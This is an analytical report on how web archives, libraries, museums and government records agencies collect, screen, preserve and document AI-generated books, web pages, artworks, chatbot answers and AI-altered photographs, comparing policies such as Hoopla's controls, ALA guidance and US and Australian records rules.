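The chatbot answers saved by the archive are weak evidence of what the public saw. A chatbot's answer can change each time because the model picks its words partly at random. It can also depend on the user's location, language, earlier conversations and subscription, and on whether the system searched the web first. The company may replace the model without changing the product's name. The archive's staff base their questions on the news, so the questions aren't a sample of what people actually ask. A historian could use the answers to compare how chatbots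 described an election in October and in November, but not to learn how many voters asked about it.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps with the random part. If a chatbot gives a false polling date in 20% of its answers to a certain question, a single capture has an 80% chance of missing the error. Ten independent captures would all miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10), and would also give a rough idea of how common the error was. But they take as much effort as asking ten different questions once. An archive could compromise by repeating a small fixed set of questions every day and asking the rest once.

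Repeated captures don't show how output differs between users, because ten captures from a fresh account in California still represent only fresh accounts in California. The archive could vary the account and location and record both, or collect conversations that users donate. Donated conversations would be closer to real use, but they raise privacy problems and come only from users willing to share them.

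### Whether to keep all of it

In the German dossier, Sven Lehmann, who chairs the culture committee of the German parliament, calls the library's refusal to decide what is relevant its "demokratische Stärke" (democratic strength). Olaf Zimmermann, who heads the German Cultural Council, argues more practically that readers in 20, 100 or 500 years may learn how people lived and thought from publications hardly anyone cares about today. Both arguments apply to generated material, though in a slightly different form. A historian won't learn much about an author's views from one generated article about dripping taps, but would learn from ten thousand of them what people were paid to publish online in 2026.

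I find no equally good argument for early exclusion on grounds of authorship.

Wrongly excluding a page is also much harder to reverse than wrongly keeping one. Staff can later filter out a saved page with a better detector, but if they mistake a human writer's page for AI output and exclude it, the page is lost once the site closes.

The case against keeping AI-generated material is mainly about resources, and storage is the weakest part of it. At the BnF's average of 37 kilobytes per file, a generated site of 100,000 files would take up 3.7 gigabytes. A thousand such sites would need 3.7 terabytes, less than 0.2% of the BnF's web archives. David Mahoney, whose work Byrne's report describes, found that the average desktop page has grown by 523% since 2010. If a quarter of pages were AI-generated and no larger than the rest, refusing them all would save at most a quarter of the space, far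 less than that growth has added.

Libraries and web archives have little staff time to check works for AI. The German National Library takes in more than 13,000 works a day and has 569 employees, according to the dossier. If checking each work took five minutes, a day's intake would need about 1,080 hours, or 135 full-time staff. The library already processes most digital deposits automatically, and it would have to automate authorship checks too. Web archives are more thinly staffed. In Byrne's report, Andrea Kocsis of the University of Edinburgh notes that a handful of people maintain Browsertrix, a widely used crawling service. The British Library's Nicola Bingham adds that many of the tools web archives use worldwide depend on small teams and insecure funding.

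Spam also does harm when a crawler can save only a fixed number of files. If the limit is a billion files a year and 200 million of those saved come from content farms, up to 200 million other files go unsaved. Karvonen writes that the period in which national libraries could preserve everything published is probably ending, and that collections built around themes or events are a partial answer. Frank Scholze, the German library's director general, similarly expects that by 2050 the difficulty will be identifying what is culturally relevant amid almost unlimited digital production.

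One option between keeping everything and refusing AI material is to crawl suspected content farms less often. The effort falls in proportion to the number of crawls, but the archive misses more short-lived pages. A site that is online for two months has a one-in-six chance of being caught by an annual crawl and a two-in-three chance of being caught by a quarterly one.

An archive could also sample very large, repetitive sites by keeping a random 1% of their pages and recording that it did so. If it kept 5,000 pages, a historian would know that they represented about 500,000 and could estimate how many of those gave medical advice, for example. The sample has to be random because the first 5,000 pages a crawler reaches will be those closest to the home page. Sampling doesn't help someone looking for a particular page, such as a person defamed by a generated article, because there is a 99%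 chance that the archive didn't keep it.

Sampling by size and repetition seems better than sampling by suspected authorship. It deals with the actual burden, treats human-written spam the same way, and doesn't require a detector. If an archive does use a detector, a false alarm would do less damage, because the wrongly flagged site would be sampled instead of lost. The choice is harder for books, because a library with a statutory duty to collect everything probably can't keep only one colouring book in a hundred unless the law changes.

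### Newspapers that block the crawlers

Archives collect AI-generated pages by default, but they no longer receive some human journalism because publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archives to train models.

Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, examined news sites' robots.txt files, where site owners list the crawlers they want to keep out. In January 2026, they found that 241 of the 1,167 news sites in a database disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. By May the number was 382, including 342 local news sites. About 93% were in the United States, and many belonged to large chains such as USA Today Co., McClatchy and Tribune Publishing. heise online's *Fighting AI training* adds that *Le Monde* and *El País* also block the archive, and that the list included no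 German sites.

The rise of more than half in four months is probably real, but the two counts aren't strictly comparable. For the second count, Deck and Tameez added crawlers to their list and checked some sites outside the original database. They also counted blocks on one crawler name that the Internet Archive says its Wayback Machine doesn't use, so a few of the blocks may have no effect. A robots.txt file is also only a request. According to heise online, the archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer always obey such files, but it appears to be respecting the recent blocks.

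People disagree about whether the publishers' fear is justified. No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, calls the concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*, and points to rate limits, filtering and monitoring that restrict bulk copying. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University quoted in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, takes it as given that companies such as OpenAI use the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, and describes the archives as collateral damage. Graham's controls may well make copying slower and easier to notice, but they can't prevent it entirely. A publisher that is suing AI companies or hoping to sell them licences has little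 to gain from keeping a second copy of its articles publicly available. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, wrote in a post quoted by Nieman Lab that the blocking "absolutely sucks" but is "also rational."

Blocking the Internet Archive harms people who had no part in the dispute. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a local newsletter in New York State, told a petition's readers that he relies heavily on archived articles from closed news outlets to cover the area. Publishers can keep their own archives, but Fortune (2026) notes that a third party's copy can be used to hold an outlet to account when it revises a story after publication. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies.

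Generated sites probably block archives less often. Content farms depend on visits from search engines, so their operators have little reason to block crawlers, though none of these sources measured how often they do. If that is right, blocking raises the AI share of an archive even when nobody publishes any more AI text. Suppose a crawl of 1,000 pages includes 200 that are AI-generated and 200 from newspapers. If all the newspapers block the crawler, the AI share rises from 20% to 25%. The effect of 382 sites is tiny across the whole web, but it could be very large in the record of one American town if the only newspaper has blocked the archive and a generated "local news" site has not.

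National libraries face some of the same barriers. Bingham reports that bot detection, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out programs) and charges for each crawl are making large-scale archiving much harder than it was a few years ago. These measures stop a crawler whether or not it obeys robots.txt. However, the law can require publishers to send copies to deposit libraries, a right the Internet Archive does not have over the American papers that block it. The German National Library receives daily newspapers as e-papers, digital editions with the same layout as print. A German paper that blocked every crawler would still have to deposit its daily edition, although the e-paper would not include corrections and rewritten headlines made on the website during the day.

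## Why do some public libraries refuse AI-generated books?

A public library that turns down a book does less damage than a web archive that fails to save a page, because readers can usually get the book elsewhere. Public libraries also pay for the books they lend and lend them under their own name, so they have more reason than deposit libraries to be selective. But only one of the policies discussed below is an outright ban. Most allow AI-generated books on certain conditions or state a preference for human work, and some AI-generated books reach readers before librarians notice that they are AI-generated.

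### How the books get in

Many AI-generated books start on self-publishing platforms. Three librarians at Salt Lake County Library in Utah say selectors are most likely to encounter these books on Amazon (Jacobs, Huggard and Wegner, *Generative AI and Collection Development Policies*, slides for a 2026 webinar). Amazon relies on customers to report publishers who ignore its disclosure rule. The technology writer Kara Swisher got fake titles removed when her *Burn Book* came out, but has acknowledged that she was in a privileged position to do so.

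Readers ask their libraries to buy books they have found on Amazon, including some that appear to be AI-generated. For *AI in Collection Development Policies*, Cherup (2024) asked other collection managers how they handled such books. Thais Rousseau of the Capital Area District Library replied that patrons were suggesting a growing number of Amazon titles that looked clearly AI-generated once a selector examined them.

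Library buyers often see little of a book before they order it. *Books by Bots* (2025), an article in the American Library Association's magazine, *American Libraries*, describes how Sondra Eklund, who buys books for a library system in Virginia, needed a children's book about pets other than cats and dogs. The catalogue showed only the cover of *Rabbits: Children's Animal Fact Book*, from a publisher called Bold Kids. The book that arrived contained the claim that rabbits can make their own clothes, and one page appeared twice. Eklund couldn't get a refund because the book was printed to order.

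Robin Bradford, who selects titles for a public library in Washington State, had a different problem with OverDrive, the company behind the Libby lending app. She discovered that software had narrated one of the library's audiobooks only when a borrower complained about a corrupt file. The supplier's record did name the narrator as "Scarlett (synthesized voice)", but this was easy to miss. Bradford then found more than 100 other titles in the collection with the same narrator.

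OverDrive lets librarians choose each title, but a library using its rival Hoopla usually takes the whole catalogue and pays for each loan, so nobody at the library has selected the individual books. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission warns that audiobooks written entirely by language models are flooding reader apps, and that some library staff may not know they are adding them. Academic libraries have had the same problem. Chau, in *Unexpected AI in the Collections*, describes an ebook of repackaged AI summaries that appeared in the University of California's library catalogue without a librarian selecting it.

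### What Hoopla changed

In February 2025, the news site 404 Media reported on AI-generated books in Hoopla's catalogue. Lit Hub's *Libraries are already contending with crappy AI-generated books* gives examples, including a fatty liver cookbook promising "2000 Days" of recipes. It also quotes librarians complaining about "vendor slurry", their name for tens of thousands of unvetted titles that crowd better books out of search results.

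Hoopla responded within weeks. Hershberger (2025) reports in *Hoopla Removes Summary Titles, AI-Generated Content* that the company emailed libraries to say it had removed some publishers and authors whose material was of poor quality. It was also removing nearly all summaries of other people's books, with exceptions such as CliffsNotes. Lynn and Lawcock write in *Can You Spot an AI-Generated Book?*, a post on the blog of Kent District Library in Michigan, that patrons there had already complained about very short, and in a few cases nonsensical, summaries of popular books. The library asked Hoopla's parent company, Midwest Tape, to block them.

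Hoopla has since added more controls. It says books from aggregators, which supply self-published titles in bulk, now go to a review team before they enter the catalogue. Hoopla's *Transparency by Design* describes a tool that lets librarians see and remove titles that the publisher or Hoopla has marked as AI-generated. Libraries can also block particular publishers or opt out of everything publishers have tagged as AI-generated.

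In January 2026, Hoopla accepted more than 75,000 titles and declined nearly 20,000 for being AI-generated or low-quality. If the 75,000 doesn't include the declined titles, Hoopla refused about a fifth of what it was offered. It doesn't report how many of the declined titles were AI-generated, or how many human-written books it rejected by mistake. The company says trained analysts look at every flagged title. At ten minutes each, reviewing the declined titles alone would take about 3,300 hours, or a month's work for roughly 20 people, so many of the reviews are probably quick.

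A more basic weakness of the opt-out is that it depends on publishers' tags. A publisher that discloses its use of AI loses sales to every library that opts out, while one that doesn't loses them only if Hoopla's own screening catches the book.

Some libraries may also not realise that they can hide Hoopla titles from their own readers. In North Olympic Library System's *Customer Comments November 2025* (2025), staff told a patron that the library had no input on which titles Hoopla adds or removes, which is true only of Hoopla's overall catalogue.

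### What the written policies require

In September 2025, American Libraries found that collection policies dealing with AI were hard to find. The Council of the American Library Association (ALA) approved national guidance on AI on 28 June 2026, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). A 30-member working group had developed it, as the ALA's *ALA Council adopts Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) explains.

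The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* describes declining "primarily AI-generated materials" as "a legitimate exercise of professional collection judgment and fiscal stewardship", provided the materials fail local standards for quality, accuracy, originality, transparency or community relevance. The ALA therefore doesn't treat AI authorship alone as a reason to refuse a book. However, the guidance is not binding and leaves the definitions of these standards to local policy, so a library could define originality in a way that excludes every AI-generated book.

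Local policies vary widely. North Olympic, in Port Angeles, Washington, adopted an AI clause early. Readers First's *eBooks, Collection Development Policies & AI* summarises the library's reasons, including concerns about authors' pay and the quality of AI work, but doesn't quote the clause. Kent District Library states its preference for human work only on its blog. The selection policy in its *KDL Policy Manual* (2026) dates from February 2023 and has no AI clause.

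The Salt Lake County Library board adopted its policy in May 2026, according to its *Library Board Minutes 05.18.2026* (2026). The other three policies in the table are *Cataloging Policy* (2025) from OWWL Library System, a group of libraries in western New York; the standards of MORE, the shared catalogue of the IFLS libraries in Wisconsin; and *Collection Materials and Selection* (2026) from MCDL, a county library in Ohio.

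| Library | Default | Exceptions | Who decides | Suspected book already owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Olympic | Has an AI clause; Readers First gives the reasons, not the wording | None described | Its librarians choose Libby titles with a state consortium | No procedure described |
| Kent District | "prioritizes human-generated content" | None stated | Executive director, who shares the work with staff | Staff remove it if it is blatantly inaccurate or poor |
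| Salt Lake County | Considers AI content "as long as it meets the existing quality standards" | None by type of AI use | More than 100 selectors, under the board's policy | Staff have removed one for poor quality |
| OWWL | AI content "may be added to the catalog only if" it meets four conditions | Bars primarily AI-generated works "misleadingly presented as human-authored" | Member library; system staff may review requests | No separate procedure |
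| MORE (IFLS) | "make every reasonable effort to avoid the purchase of AI-generated content" | AI-assisted works | Owning library, after IFLS staff investigate | Owner may keep it, with a catalogue note |
| MCDL | AI works "may be added" if they meet the ordinary criteria | None | Executive director, under the board's policies | Ordinary rules; a resident may request a review in writing |

The table shows no flat ban at any of these six libraries. The clearest ban that Jacobs and colleagues quote comes from Jasper-Dubois County Public Library, which "does not purchase, acquire, or accept donations of" books written primarily by AI. Among the more permissive policies, MCDL's sentence is almost identical to the one that Salt Lake County's librarians proposed and to a clause in Calgary Public Library's *Board Policies*, so libraries seem to be borrowing one another's wording.

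The policies differ most over partly generated books. Bradford's audiobooks came from Lukeman Literary Management, which has more than 2,000 entries in the US Copyright Office's records, many of which exclude AI-generated text from the copyright claim. Humans wrote 60% to 80% of one thriller, *Fatal Choice*, and revised nearly all of the rest, according to its entry. Jasper-Dubois could buy that book because it wasn't primarily written by AI. Libraries in MORE are supposed to try to avoid it, because MORE counts anything "wholly or partially created" by AI as generated.

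A library that applied MORE's definition literally would also turn away *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, a novel that won a major Japanese literary prize in 2024 and that almost any selector would want. Its author said ChatGPT wrote about 5% of it, mainly the replies of an AI character. Salt Lake County owns a copy.

Wisconsin's rules are also inconsistent about audiobooks. MORE tells libraries to avoid AI-generated audio editions of human-written books but allows "AI-assisted" works, and IFLS puts human-written audiobooks with an AI voice in that category. A selector there could therefore justify accepting or rejecting one.

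Salt Lake County's internal guidelines are more useful to a selector than any of these clauses. Staff are more likely to buy an AI-narrated audiobook if no human recording exists, an AI translation if someone has verified its quality, or an experimental work in which the AI is part of the point. They are less likely to buy an AI-generated book when a human has written something similar or better. Some staff wanted to exclude all AI-generated material, while others wanted no extra standards. The team cancelled a planned training session after complaints about its content and tone.

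### Checking a suspicious title

A selector usually starts by checking the author. Jacobs and colleagues looked up Bob Mather, the name on the book *Coding for Kids*. The Amazon biography described Bob Mather as a pen name for a group of books and, in the next line, as a former automotive engineer. They found no website or other trace of such a person. That is suspicious, but pen names are much older than AI. Noah Lukeman, who runs the agency behind Bradford's audiobooks, pointed out that J. K. Rowling and Stephen King have used them. Evidence that an author exists is also easy to fake, since a model can produce a portrait, a biography and a website in minutes. Even a real author with a long career may use AI without mentioning it.

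Librarians can next check the publisher. Bold Kids, for example, has no website and names no authors, yet offers nearly 500 books. But avoiding every unfamiliar publisher would also exclude many independent authors who write their own books, some of whom live near the library. Independent authors accounted for nearly half of the ebooks sold at retail in 2024, against 20% for the five biggest publishers, according to figures that Hoopla quotes from the research firm Bookstat. Choosing only familiar publishers isn't a reliable safeguard either, because most publishers don't often identify books that authors wrote with AI, according to Lynn and Lawcock.

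The number of books an author publishes can suggest AI use. Salt Lake County's board heard about an author who went from roughly six books a year to ninety. A jump like that is better evidence of AI use than a high total, because teams of human writers have long shared a single pen name. But anyone who wants to avoid suspicion can divide ninety books a year among fifteen invented names, so that each name publishes only six.

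If sample pages are available, the selector can look for mistakes. A Chinese New Year picture book that Salt Lake County bought and later removed had a hand with an extra finger, a two-headed snake, and text too dense for small children. Such mistakes were typical of older models, but current ones make far fewer, so a selector who relies on them will mostly catch old or careless books. Bad pages also don't prove that AI was involved. A Kent District librarian accidentally bought a makeup guide with no pictures and advice such as "apply the eyeliner", which would be useless whether a person or AI wrote it. Detectors can help with longer samples, subject to the error rates discussed earlier.

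These signs can also conflict. Salt Lake County staff asked whether AI had produced *A Day at the Beach: What Could Go Wrong?* by Brian Trull, because some wording was awkward and the perspective in some pictures looked odd. But Trull has a detailed biography, a photograph and active social media accounts, and the book credits an illustrator. The librarians found no statement that AI was involved, and they don't exclude books merely for looking AI-generated.

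The supplier's record is the most informative place to look because it may state directly whether AI was used. A narrator called "Digital Voice Mike" shows that an audiobook's voice is synthetic, but not whether AI wrote the text. The Copyright Office's records are also worth searching, since US copyright applicants must disclose AI-generated material. An empty field, however, may mean either that nobody used AI or that nobody mentioned it. Requiring suppliers to disclose AI use and auditing them would help more than another checklist. Shari Laster of Arizona State University's library, replying to Cherup, suggested that OverDrive could do both instead of only requesting the information.

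### The case for refusing

Accuracy is the strongest reason in subjects where a mistake can injure someone. The New York Mycological Society has warned against AI-written guides to wild mushrooms because the choice of book "can literally mean life or death". Defenders of permissive policies reply that libraries already reject inaccurate books, and Salt Lake County returned a Michael Jackson biography with fabricated content. But selectors can't read everything they buy. They have always relied on signs of care such as fluent prose and a professional layout, which AI has made easy to produce. As models improve, errors become rarer but harder to notice among otherwise good pages. A library therefore has good reason to insist on a named, qualified author for a foraging or medical guide, but much less reason to do so for a thriller.

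Bradford objects to the deception. Readers who see an author's name assume that it belongs to a person, and she doubts that the many patrons who enjoy the Lukeman books know about the AI. Lukeman's comparison with Rowling and King doesn't really answer this, because a reader of a pseudonymous novel is mistaken only about which person wrote it. Still, telling readers would end the deception, so a library could keep the books.

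Some librarians object to how companies trained the models. North Olympic's reasons include concerns about authors' pay and the use of pirated copies of their books as training data. Sarah Manning, who selects books for Boise Public Library in Idaho, leans towards keeping AI-generated material out of libraries and considers it a form of plagiarism. She still bought *The Funny Bear's Very Scary Journey*, which has a human author and pictures from the image generator Midjourney, partly because a patron had asked for it.

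A library that refuses AI-generated books on these grounds expresses solidarity with writers but puts little pressure on the companies that trained the models, since they earn their money from subscriptions, not from selling books to libraries. Applied consistently, the same grounds would also be a reason to refuse books that human authors edited with these models, which MORE and Waterloo Public Library explicitly allow.

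Limited budgets are a more practical reason. Money spent on a generated book about rabbits can't be spent on a better one, and a patron with a chatbot can get a similar text for free. Jacobs and colleagues concede that budget alone may decide the question for some libraries, and describe their own budget as generous. But they argue that low-quality AI-generated books may become the cheapest and easiest for people with little money to get, so libraries should offer the best versions available. That supports buying good AI-generated books where nothing else exists, but a library with a small budget can help the same readers by buying good human-written ones.

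### The case for admitting them

Readers' preferences are some reason to admit AI-generated books. Bradford's patrons like the thrillers, and Manning's patron wanted the bear book. Audiobooks are the most persuasive example, because publishers can use AI narration to release titles that would otherwise have no audio edition, which helps people who can read only by listening. Salt Lake County's board also heard that a ban might exclude disabled authors who use tools such as text-to-speech. This argument is weaker, because software that reads a draft aloud doesn't write any of it, and a carefully worded ban wouldn't affect it.

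Intellectual freedom is harder to apply. Kent District's manual forbids removing material because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". A selector who rejects a generated book for factual errors about rabbits clearly follows that rule, but one who rejects an accurate book out of opposition to AI companies comes closer to breaking it. Rejecting a book could suppress the views of the person who prompted the model, even if the model has none. The ALA's guidance also warns against AI tools that flag or suppress materials in ways that undermine intellectual freedom, which should concern a library planning to reject whatever a detector flags.

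Existing quality rules are mostly enough for deciding which books a library should want, but they are less help to staff in recognising those books. Salt Lake County's librarians proposed giving AI content "increased scrutiny", and a participant in the WebJunction webinar chat immediately asked how that would work in practice.

Bans also risk excluding books written by people. Brian Trull's book was questioned but not rejected, though a stricter library might have turned it away because of some awkward sentences. An author may never learn that a selector passed over a book, but a public catalogue note about suspected AI content, like those in the IFLS system, could damage the author's reputation. Libraries should therefore require stronger evidence to add a note than to decide not to buy a book.

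### Banning AI or banning concealment

A library that bans all AI-generated books would have quite a different collection from one that bans only undisclosed ones. *The Funny Bear's Very Scary Journey* would pass a disclosure rule but fail a strict ban, because it credits Midjourney on its cover. So would *I Am Code*, a book of AI poems in Salt Lake County's collection that explains how its makers produced them. The hedgehog picture book would fail both because it has an invented author and doesn't mention AI. OWWL's policy comes closest to a disclosure rule. OWWL accepts primarily AI-generated works if they aren't misleadingly presented as human-authored and they meet its other conditions.

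A ban also gives publishers a reason to hide their use of AI, since disclosing it loses a sale that they might otherwise keep. A disclosure rule doesn't penalize honesty and may reward it. Salt Lake County's library staff, for example, are more likely to buy a book that explains its use of AI. A publisher determined to lie could get around either rule. Nick Tanzi, assistant director of South Huntington Public Library in New York, told American Libraries that "the worst policy is policy you can't enforce", or one that a library enforces very unevenly. He blames enforcement problems on the lack of disclosure from publishers and vendors, which would hamper both rules.

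For most lending libraries, the better default seems to be requiring disclosure of AI use, along with ordinary quality standards and extra caution about health and safety. The rule should exempt minor uses such as spellchecking, which few readers would want to be told about, and libraries need a way to pass the disclosure on to readers. Salt Lake County's draft promised to mark AI material in the catalogue "when possible", but by May the committee had put quality standards ahead of labelling because publishers and catalogue records don't consistently mention AI. Libraries could shift some of the work of identifying AI material to suppliers by making disclosure a condition of purchase, with a refund if the publisher concealed the use of AI. Eklund might then have got her money back for the rabbit book if she could prove how it was made.

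## How do museums and archives handle AI art and AI-altered records?

A museum that collects AI art knows that AI was involved and usually wants the work for that reason, so it seldom faces the concealment that troubles public libraries. But it may also hold photographs that people use as evidence, and an undisclosed AI edit could make one of those worthless. At the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) in London, one department covers both digital art and photography. A curator there could reasonably acquire a drawing made with a neural network but turn down a retouched news photograph, because the museum would present the drawing as AI art and the photograph as a record of what was in front of the camera.

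### What museums acquire

An AI artwork can include finished pictures or video, the program that makes them, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training data, the computer and screens, and instructions for showing the work again. Museums hold very different combinations of these parts.

The Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York announced that it had acquired Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised*, a three-part work that continuously generates new forms on a large media wall (MoMA, 2023). Refik Anadol Studio trained a model on 138,151 images from the museum's collection and used its own software, the Latent Space Browser, to explore what the model could produce. MoMA's catalogue entry for *Unsupervised* lists the medium as "custom hardware and software" with a generative algorithm. The entry doesn't itemise the files, so outsiders can't tell whether the museum holds the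 model's weights, the source code or the training images.

How well the museum could repair Anadol's work would depend on which parts it has. If it has only a working machine, staff can copy the disk but would struggle to adapt the program to new hardware. If they have the model's weights without the studio's software, they could probably generate new pictures but not reproduce the way the work moves between them. Rebuilding the work from a description would be expensive. Engel's *Machine Learning in Art* reports Anadol's estimate that compiling the data and building the application for such a work can take a team more than six months.

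MoMA called the gift a "landmark acquisition", but the museum has a financial interest in the project, which began online as a series of NFTs (blockchain tokens that record ownership of digital items). According to Artnet News, MoMA received 17% of the first sales and gets 5% of resales.

The V&A has been more specific about *MEMORY* by the artist Sougwen Chung. Chung trained a neural network on two decades of her own drawings, and a robot arm guided by the network draws beside her in live performances. According to Mitchell's *The Algorithmic Gesture*, the V&A holds a print of one of the joint drawings, a film about the process, and a 3D-printed sculpture with a USB drive inside. The museum couldn't have the robot arm because Chung still uses it, the curator Pita Arreola explains in Outland's *Victoria and Albert Museum*. Arreola also says that Chung considers the robot's performance the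 core of the artwork. The V&A therefore owns good evidence of the performance but can't stage it.

Accounts of the USB drive differ. Mitchell says it holds the image dataset and "details of the RNN model" (a recurrent neural network, suited to sequences such as pen strokes). Those details could be only a description. In *V&A Museum Collects MEMORY (D.O.U.G._2)*, Arreola and Chung both say the museum has the model itself. A future conservator who had the model's weights, a suitable robotic arm and control software might get the same model drawing again. If the museum has only the dataset and a description, the conservator would have to train a new model, which would draw similarly but not identically.

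Chung also keeps adding drawings to the dataset, so the V&A's copy captures one stage of a continuing project. The sculpture's clear resin deteriorates over time, which Chung compares to the decay of data. USB drives also fail, so the files need a second copy on managed storage, but neither Mitchell nor Arreola mentions one.

Conservators at Colección SOLO, a private collection in Madrid, have published far more detail about Mario Klingemann's *Memories of Passersby I* (2018), in which two screens show an endless stream of portraits of people who don't exist. Betancor, Finn and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Art*, describe a computer, housed in a chestnut cabinet, that holds all the trained networks and generates each portrait on the spot. The greatest risk was losing the algorithm, as Klingemann told them that the cabinet and screens are not essential to the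 work.

The team therefore packaged the software, with the other programs it depends on, into a container that can run on other computers. They found out what it needed by trial and error, without examining the code. They considered this approach compatible with a licence clause protecting the artist's right to the work's integrity. The container still relies on the host computer to display the pictures. If that connection stops working in 20 years, staff who have never studied the code may find it hard to fix.

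### Why a work that keeps generating has no single authentic copy

An archive can compare a copy of a digital photograph with the master file, but Klingemann's work has no master image. The system generates each portrait from its previous output and saves none of them. A video of the work running for an hour in 2019 is an authentic record of that hour, but it shows the same faces every time someone plays it, whereas the work never repeats a sequence.

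MoMA's curators told Artnet News that live input from the atmosphere also subtly alters the images in *Unsupervised*. To recreate one afternoon's images exactly, the museum would presumably need the software, the same random numbers and a log of every measurement that fed into the work. Even then, the replay would be no more the real *Unsupervised* than the images from any other afternoon.

Checksums can still show whether the stored program has changed, but not whether the work is running properly. Betancor and colleagues tested the container with a graphics card almost 45% faster than the original. They consider the work's tempo essential, so a future installer may have to slow the hardware down. An unaltered program could therefore match its checksums and still run too fast. A version rewritten for a new operating system might run properly even though its checksums would be entirely different.

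Conservators work around this by documenting how the work behaves. The Smithsonian American Art Museum, whose conservator Dan Finn advised the Madrid team, writes an identity report listing the characteristics that any successful showing must keep. For each exhibition, staff also write an iteration report describing in detail how the work looked and ran. Going by Klingemann's account of his work, its identity report would include its pace and the constant supply of new faces, but could leave out the chestnut cabinet. Comparing iteration reports over time might also reveal gradual changes that no single installer would notice.

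This approach requires a program that the museum can run. Engel (2025) classifies AI artworks partly by whether the artist used a proprietary model, an open-source one or one built for the purpose. An artist who makes pictures with a company's text-to-image service usually can't hand over the model's weights, and the company may withdraw the model. A museum can still collect the pictures and the prompts. If it wants a work that keeps generating new pictures, it should find out who controls the model before accepting the gift.

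### Prompts and meeting summaries as official records

Government archives have to decide which AI by-products are evidence of what officials did. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) covers this in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent to agencies in August 2026. Under the guidance, whether AI material is a federal record depends mainly on whether staff then use it in official business, rely on it for a decision, or circulate it. An agency doesn't create a federal record just by using AI.

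In one of NARA's examples, an employee asks a chatbot some preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes the paper's focus and never uses the answers. The questions and answers are probably not records. In another, an agency's security staff save a log of an employee's AI activity and use it to investigate the employee, which makes the log a record. NARA also suggests that staff who answer freedom-of-information requests may have to keep the prompts they used to search for documents, in case they later need to prove how they searched.

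Australia starts from the opposite presumption. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, all AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record. Staff can still destroy low-value material once nobody needs it, so the two countries often reach similar results.

| Material | United States | Australia |
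|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer that nobody used | Probably not a record | A record, but staff can usually destroy it when they no longer need it |
| Draft transcript replaced by minutes | Can go once the minutes exist, if it is an "intermediary" record | For routine, low-level meetings, can go once the agency has accepted and filed the minutes |
| AI summary that serves as the official minutes | A record, with the same retention period as other minutes of that kind | The same period as equivalent human-written minutes, with a note if nobody checked it |
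| Prompts | Probably a record if staff saved them in an agency system and circulated or used them officially | Usually no need to keep them, except as evidence for high-value records or decisions |

Neither country has a special retention period for AI-written documents. An American agency keeps an AI-written email for as long as any other email of that type because, in NARA's words, "the fact that AI was used is secondary". Staff can destroy a record needed for less than 180 days once they have finished with it, unless the record is required to meet a financial or legal obligation. NARA's general schedules don't yet cover datasets that agencies keep solely to train AI, so an agency needs its own NARA-approved schedule before it can destroy them.

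The Australian advice is stricter about context. If an agency files an AI transcript without checking it, staff should state in the title or notes that the record is AI-generated and its content unconfirmed. If an agency's risk assessment shows that it should keep prompts but it can't, it may need to reconsider using AI for the task. NARA's memo has no comparable labelling rule, so a historian reading an American meeting summary in 2050 may not know whether anyone at the meeting had checked it. A careful agency would keep the recording until someone who attended had checked the summary against it.

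The UK National Archives doesn't appear to have published a rule on keeping prompts or AI meeting summaries, even though it has piloted AI transcription of some of its own meetings, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Archives*. It does advise that civil servants' AI outputs belong to the Crown if the provider's terms assign them to the user.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, comes closer to a retention rule. The ICO says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts and outputs staff create for work are subject to information requests, and that a public body must search any chat history its AI tool has kept. Staff should move official information from the tool to a managed system "with appropriate retention periods", but the ICO does not set those periods. According to the UK government's *Guidance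 for the management of Private Office information and records*, departments must transfer historically valuable records to The National Archives within 20 years. Archivists may therefore not see a 2026 meeting summary until 2046, when the chat that produced it probably no longer exists. *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study from Loughborough and Oxford universities, notes that many institutions are writing their own AI policies and recommends a unified framework.

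### A photojournalist's files

Archives that accept private papers have to rely more on conversations with donors. Murray and Sternfeld ask how an archivist could verify that AI hasn't distorted a photojournalist's pictures of an event. There seems to be no standard set of questions for donors yet, so practice is informal and archivists have to adapt what they already do with other digital collections.

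The archivist should ask for the camera originals as well as the edited pictures. Raw files are best because they hold the sensor's readings with little processing. Many phones merge several exposures and clean up the result before saving a picture, so some photographers have no unprocessed original to give. The archivist also needs to know which programs and plug-ins the photographer used, who else edited the pictures, and which versions a newspaper published. The archivist should ask whether any tool added or removed objects, extended the edges of the frame or filled in missing detail. Asking only "Did you use AI?" is too vague, because a photographer may not think of noise removal as AI.

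Comparing each edited picture with its original is the most useful test. If a donor supplies 600 edited photographs of a protest and the raw files for 580 of them, software can align each pair and ignore overall changes in brightness and colour, so that a removed placard shows up as a patch of difference. Staff then examine only the pairs with such patches. They can check the 20 photographs without originals against the frames taken just before and after, or against other photographers' pictures of the same moment. Some newer cameras sign their files at capture, which helps if the signature survives.

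Even apart from its false alarms, a detector is a weaker test than comparison with the originals, which shows what changed. A detector may show only that something looks suspicious.

Murray and Sternfeld want collections to be able to state who made an item, with which tool and when, and how it was submitted and stored. For the protest pictures, the archivist should also keep the donor's statements separate from the archive's own findings. A note such as "The donor reports no AI editing; staff compared 580 pictures with raw files and found local changes in four; 20 had no original" is far more useful than "authentic". If a newspaper printed one of the four altered pictures, the archive should also keep the printed version and describe it as such, because it is evidence of what readers saw.

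### An author's chatbot transcripts

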